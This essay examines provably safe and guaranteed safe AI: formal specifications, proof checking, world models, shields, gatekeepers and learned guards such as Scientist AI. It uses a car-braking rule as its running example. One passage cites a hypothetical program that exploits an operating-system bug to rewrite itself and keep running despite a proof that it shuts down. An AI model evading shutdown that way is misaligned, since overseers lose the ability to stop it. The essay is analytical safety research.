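The engineers want a proof that the car always stops before it reaches the obstacle. At 20 meters per second, or 72 km/h, the rule applies the brakes at 40 meters. In the worst case, the obstacle is just over 40 meters away at one reading, so the car travels 2 more meters before the next. It travels another 10 meters in the half second the brakes take to grip, which leaves 28. If the brakes slow the car by 8 meters per second every second, it needs v²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop, and 3 meters remain. The same reasoning works at every speed, because 0.6v covers the two delays, v²/16 covers the braking, and the 3 meters are a margin.

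A proof checker can confirm this algebra, but the proof rests on several assumptions:

- The brakes grip within half a second and then slow the car by at least 8 meters per second every second.
- The car doesn't speed up before the brakes grip.
- The obstacle stands still and comes into view while the car still has room to stop.
- The speed reading is exact, and the distance reading is never more than 3 meters too long.

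Most of the difficulty in building a safe system lies in these assumptions and in the steps that produced the rule.

### From the network to the rule

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose doing this for powerful AI in general. Neural networks would discover knowledge and algorithms. AI tools would then rewrite these discoveries as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Powerful computers would run only such code. In a later talk, Tegmark compared this to spaceflight. If Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for his code and verify it rather than put him on board to steer.

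The plan doesn't account for training, which requires running an unproved network on the kind of powerful computer that is supposed to block it. The developers would need an exception to this rule and a way to contain the network during training.

The next step is to get a readable form that is faithful to what the network learned. Suppose the extraction program returns a simpler rule, "brake if d ≤ 2v". This rule works at speeds up to 20 meters per second, and most of the test drives were in cities, so it nearly always agrees with the network. But at 30 meters per second, it brakes at 60 meters when the car needs about 77, so the car can hit the obstacle at 15 meters per second. Average fidelity would still be high, but an attempt to prove the rule safe would reveal the error because the algebra fails at high speeds.

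If engineers deploy only the extracted rule, a proof about that rule protects them even if the rule doesn't match the network it came from, but only for the properties they thought to specify. The proof doesn't cover the car if the network still controls it and engineers treat the rule as a description of the network.

The extracted rule may also leave out some of the network's relevant knowledge. Suppose the network learned to brake earlier when the road looks wet, but the rule uses only speed and distance. The proof still holds because it assumes dry-road braking. On a wet road where the car slows by only 5 meters per second each second, a car following the proved rule can hit the obstacle at 11 meters per second, while the network would have stopped it in time. The engineers could keep the network to estimate how slippery the road is, but then the proof has to assume that the estimate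 is right.

Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with intelligence. Cats can't write code, people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code, and something close to superintelligence should be very good at it. The conjecture is plausible for knowledge that has a short description. But the difference between cats and people may be due more to language than to intelligence, and skilled ball players were no better than others at describing how they catch.

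Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI may be able to convert all its own knowledge into code only once it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board, because people are the only species that does this fairly well. Some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore suggested having a second AI study the first one's weights. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, objected that such methods lagged far behind what models could do, and that a method that worked would also help people build more powerful AI. The first objection still holds for language models, although researchers can now describe many more of their parts.

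### What the distance refers to

The rule defines d as the distance to the nearest obstacle, but the car computes d from sensor data and probably from the output of another network that finds obstacles in camera pictures. If that network doesn't treat a person lying in the road as an obstacle, d may be the distance to a parked car farther on. The computer will then follow the rule perfectly and drive over the person. This is the same failure as counting the pedestrian as a red light.

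Extra sensors help if they fail independently. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that failure rates then multiply. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both miss only one in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also make the radar miss, both miss about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors among the problems researchers still have to solve.

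### Writing down what people want

A formal specification has to capture what people actually want from the system. The rule "the car never touches an obstacle" is precise, but a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. A car that brakes fully for a plastic bag on the highway also satisfies it, although the truck behind may hit the car.

The specification is one of three components in "guaranteed safe AI", the family of methods that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The others are a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier, which produces a proof or some other quantitative guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. Our braking requirement is at level 3, a handwritten rule for one limited property. At level 4, the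 specification is written in logic but uses neural networks to define human concepts.

Level 4 shows how a specification can become as opaque as the system it is meant to control. Suppose the car has to give people more room than other obstacles. Nobody can define "person" as a formula over pixel values, so the engineers use a trained classifier. The specification then contains a neural network, and writing that network out as a formula wouldn't make it easier to read.

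One reply is to avoid such concepts where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't specify what it means to recognize an object correctly. The rule "don't hit anything solid", for example, doesn't require a definition of a person. Other useful specifications are also narrow, such as requiring that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials or that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens.

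A specification can also be much shorter than the program it describes. A specification for sorting, for example, only needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input and that no item be larger than the next. Mayer expects specifications to be shorter on average, but doubts that this helps when they must refer to the real world. Nobody knows how to state formally that a system must not kill people, although a programmer can specify a chess program completely.

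Approximations become less safe as systems become more capable. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop tracking it when a powerful system searches for ways to score well. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications for such systems may need to be highly accurate. They suggest that AI could propose specifications and find cases where two of them disagree. This would help people notice mistakes, but people would still have to decide what they want.

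### Checking the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Their example checker, for a system called Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python. As with Lean's kernel, people have to trust only this small program and not the AI that found the proof. Without a separate checker, a mistake or a deception in the AI's proof would end up in the car.

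Tegmark reports that language models succeeded 96% of the time at proving that existing code met its specification, up from 68% a year earlier. When people supplied only the specification and the models had to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt wastes time but doesn't compromise safety, because the checker rejects it. The rates are probably higher now, given that AI agents have since proved results in Lean as hard as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations.

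Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only adequate standard. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that is true in every possible case has a proof. So if there is no proof that a computer system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently intelligent adversary may find it. In the case of our rule, there is no proof that the car stops on every road, because it doesn't stop on ice. But in practice people only know that they haven't found a proof, and one may exist that is too long to find. Requiring proof would therefore block some safe systems as well as dangerous ones.

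### A model of the road

A valid proof guarantees nothing about a real car unless its assumptions hold on real roads. In Mayer's example, a program carries a proof that it will shut itself down within a day, but it exploits a bug in the operating system, rewrites itself and keeps running. The proof was correct, but it left out the operating system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

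They give a simple formula for how much such errors matter. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will satisfy its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Our car makes 36,000 braking decisions an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% chance of getting through an hour safely, and about 70% for ten hours. The true chance could be much higher, because most errors in the model wouldn't cause a crash. But a guarantee that is useful over the life of a car requires an extremely accurate model.

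Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such models are out of reach for the threats that matter most. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't cover the physical landing or even a faulty transistor. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

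Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. For social harms such as misinformation, it isn't clear whose minds the model should include, because anyone might read a chatbot's answer and repeat it.

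Omohundro replies, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), that nobody needs to predict what every sequence of DNA would do. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the synthesizer would need only a proof that it makes nothing else. This is a good answer for the synthesizer, but it leaves the hard judgment to the board and would also block harmless new sequences that researchers need. The approach doesn't help with misinformation, since nobody can list every acceptable sentence.

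Dickson also believes that advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe calls this description unfair, because a specification can allow a small, stated probability of harm. That makes the goal more realistic, but someone still has to justify the probability.

Nora Ammann, who worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in the same essay that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 10 or 49. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen and possibly more. For the car, engineers could replace the assumption of dry-road braking with a much weaker assumption. The table shows where the rule would then have to apply the brakes for a car traveling at 20 meters per second.

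| Weakest braking the proof allows for | Distance at which the car brakes |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s lost per second (dry road) | 40 m |
| 5 m/s (wet road) | 55 m |
| 3 m/s (snow) | 82 m |
| 1 m/s (ice) | 215 m |

The same method can handle people without predicting what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviors for each person and proving that the system is safe under all of those behaviors. If people near the road might run in any direction at 3 meters per second, they can cover about 9 meters while the car stops. Adding that to the dry-road distance would account for their movement, but the car would then brake for everyone on the sidewalk within 50 meters and be unable to get through a town.

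This is why one commenter on Ammann's essay called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Another asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. The first commenter also complained that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to argue that their methods are feasible, but general AI to argue that they are necessary. That seems the most damaging criticism, because success in closed settings is little evidence of success with general AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but similarly thinks that many papers claim too much for it (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024).

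Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong reason to write the model down, even if no proof follows. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must itself have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. But a model accurate enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may be far too rough for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan the AI might try.

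### Guarding the network instead of replacing it

Engineers can avoid extraction by putting an explicit layer between the network and the brakes, a method called shielding. The network drives, but whenever the obstacle comes within the distance set in our rule, the shield overrides the network and applies the brakes. Marra and colleagues explain that a shield can check, restrict, repair or reject an action. It can also operate during training, so that the network can learn to avoid crashes without having to crash.

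A shield doesn't require a faithful account of the network, however much of the network's knowledge is hidden, but all the other requirements remain. The shield still needs correct distances and realistic assumptions about the brakes, and it prevents only the harms that someone specified. The computation needed to work out what is safe can also grow steeply with how far ahead the shield has to check. With five possible actions every tenth of a second, there are nearly 10 million sequences of actions in one second. Our shield avoids this because a formula summarizes everything that matters about stopping, but most tasks have no such formula.

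Omohundro describes "gatekeepers" that work in a similar way for more powerful AI. The AI can do any calculations, but it has to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

Bengio's Scientist AI would use a trained model as the guard. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a promotional article from November 2026, Scientist AI will have no goals of its own and will only make predictions about the world. It will first be used to estimate the probability that another AI's action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

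One way to make such estimates is to keep several theories in play and weight each by how well it explains the data. Suppose the guard gives a 95% probability to the theory that the road is dry and 5% to the theory that it is wet. Waiting until 40 meters to brake is safe on the dry road and causes a crash on the wet one. The probability of harm is then

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5%

If the limit is 1%, the guard makes the car brake earlier. A guard that considered only the most likely theory would have estimated no risk. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, describe how neural networks could learn to sample theories this way. They suggest favoring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

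Unlike a shield, Scientist AI could therefore assess harms that nobody can define formally. But a learned guard can be wrong, like any neural network. If it puts the chance of a wet road at 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, it could let a dangerous action through. In July 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* in Digital Journal reported that LawZero had published a formal safety case, a structured argument that the design is safe. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so people can't yet test the system.

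### Knowledge written for people to judge

Much of what a network learns may be possible to state in words even if nobody can turn it into code. Imitative generalization, an idea that the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes described in 2020 and 2021, makes use of this. An AI searches for a text z that would help people predict the data, and scores each candidate by

P(z) × P(data | z)

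P(z) is how plausible people find the text z before they look at the data, and the other factor is how well they predict the data when they use the text. People, or a model trained to imitate them, then use the highest-scoring text to judge new situations.

Suppose the data are records of how far cars took to stop. One candidate text is "cars need more room when the road shines", which people consider 50% likely to be true. Another is "cars need more room when their license plate ends in 7", which they consider 0.01% likely. By coincidence, the second fits the records better, giving them a probability of 0.01 compared with 0.001 for the first. Multiplying the two probabilities for each text still gives the first a much higher score, 0.0005 compared with 0.000001. A network trained only to fit the records might have learned the coincidence.

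The method, which is still largely a proposal, could recover the knowledge about wet roads that our extracted rule lost, and people could object to a bad idea before anyone used it. It doesn't give a proof, and it works only as well as people's judgment of what is plausible. A text containing everything a language model has learned would be far too long to read, so people would need AI help to judge it, and they would have to trust that help.

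### After the proof

A system that meets all these requirements at first can later stop meeting them. As the brakes wear, the car may slow by only 6 meters per second every second instead of 8. A car traveling at 20 meters per second can then still be moving at 8 meters per second when it hits the obstacle, although the rule and its proof haven't changed. The rule can also go out of date if the network keeps learning from new drives, so someone has to extract it again and prove the new version.

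Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check whether the assumptions still hold while a system runs, and a simpler backup system that depends on weaker assumptions. A monitor could measure how quickly the car slows each time it brakes. If the figure falls below 8, the backup could slow the car and switch to the rule for snow. This would work well for gradual wear but not for the first patch of ice, because the monitor would detect the ice only when the driver needed the brakes.

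People also have to be willing to use the result. If the car brakes 82 meters from everything in case there is snow, many owners will switch the system off. More generally, companies won't replace a neural network with verified software that does the job much worse unless someone forces them to.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect verified software to perform worse than neural networks. They argue that networks are better only at learning, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it at least as efficiently. This is true of addition, but it is much less clear for recognizing faces or writing essays, where the network may have learned thousands of overlapping patterns instead of a compact algorithm. For instance, the purely symbolic AlexNot solved far fewer puzzles than the best language models.

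Omohundro goes further in a comment on Ammann's essay, arguing that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. A skeptical commenter asked what share of economically valuable work people could specify formally. Without a good answer, it is hard to tell whether such an AI would replace most uses of today's systems or only a few.

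Governments could also remove the competition. Tegmark has proposed making AGI illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell drugs without them. That would work only if every country with powerful computers enforced it.

### How far the plans have got

The largest public effort to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control systems such as energy grids with mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

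The program has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had canceled a plan to fund specialized AI for writing proofs because general models had improved so quickly that they would probably acquire the ability anyway. Ammann, who now directs the program, explained in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that work went to software tools for modeling and verification. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

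According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page, a planned second round of projects on physical systems won't go ahead. The program now concentrates on cybersecurity and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids and air traffic control. ARIA attributes the change in focus to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method. Still, the program has moved from roads and grids toward software, where accurate world models are easiest to write.

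The new focus has a good precedent in HACMS, a US military research program that put formally verified software, including a small operating system core called seL4, into real vehicles, among them a helicopter that carries people. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. Ammann notes that the effort of writing such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the software, which AI might now change. As AI does more of the proving, mistakes in the specifications and assumptions become the main danger, so part of the current program aims to help people check them.

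The table gives the clearest success for each requirement and an example of where it runs out.

| Requirement | Clearest success so far | Not yet achieved for |
|---|---|---|
| Readable form faithful to the network | Programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks | Whole language models |
| Symbols with the intended meanings | Handwritten digits | Street scenes |
| No relevant knowledge left behind | Binary addition | Recognizing objects |
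| Specification of what people want | Security properties of software | "Harm" and "deception" |
| Check by a trusted tool | Research mathematics in Lean | Most large software |
| Accurate world model | Aircraft controllers in known conditions | Traffic, viruses and societies |
| Upkeep | Monitors with backup systems | Sudden changes nobody modeled |
| Competitive performance | Tasks with a short, exact method | Vision and open-ended writing |

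The successes come from different systems. People wrote seL4, so nobody had to extract its knowledge from a network or work out what its symbols meant. AlphaProof has a trusted checker, but people still can't read its learned intuition about which step to try next. The clearest example of getting from a trained network to a machine-checked proof is still binary addition, which involves no sensors, roads or people.
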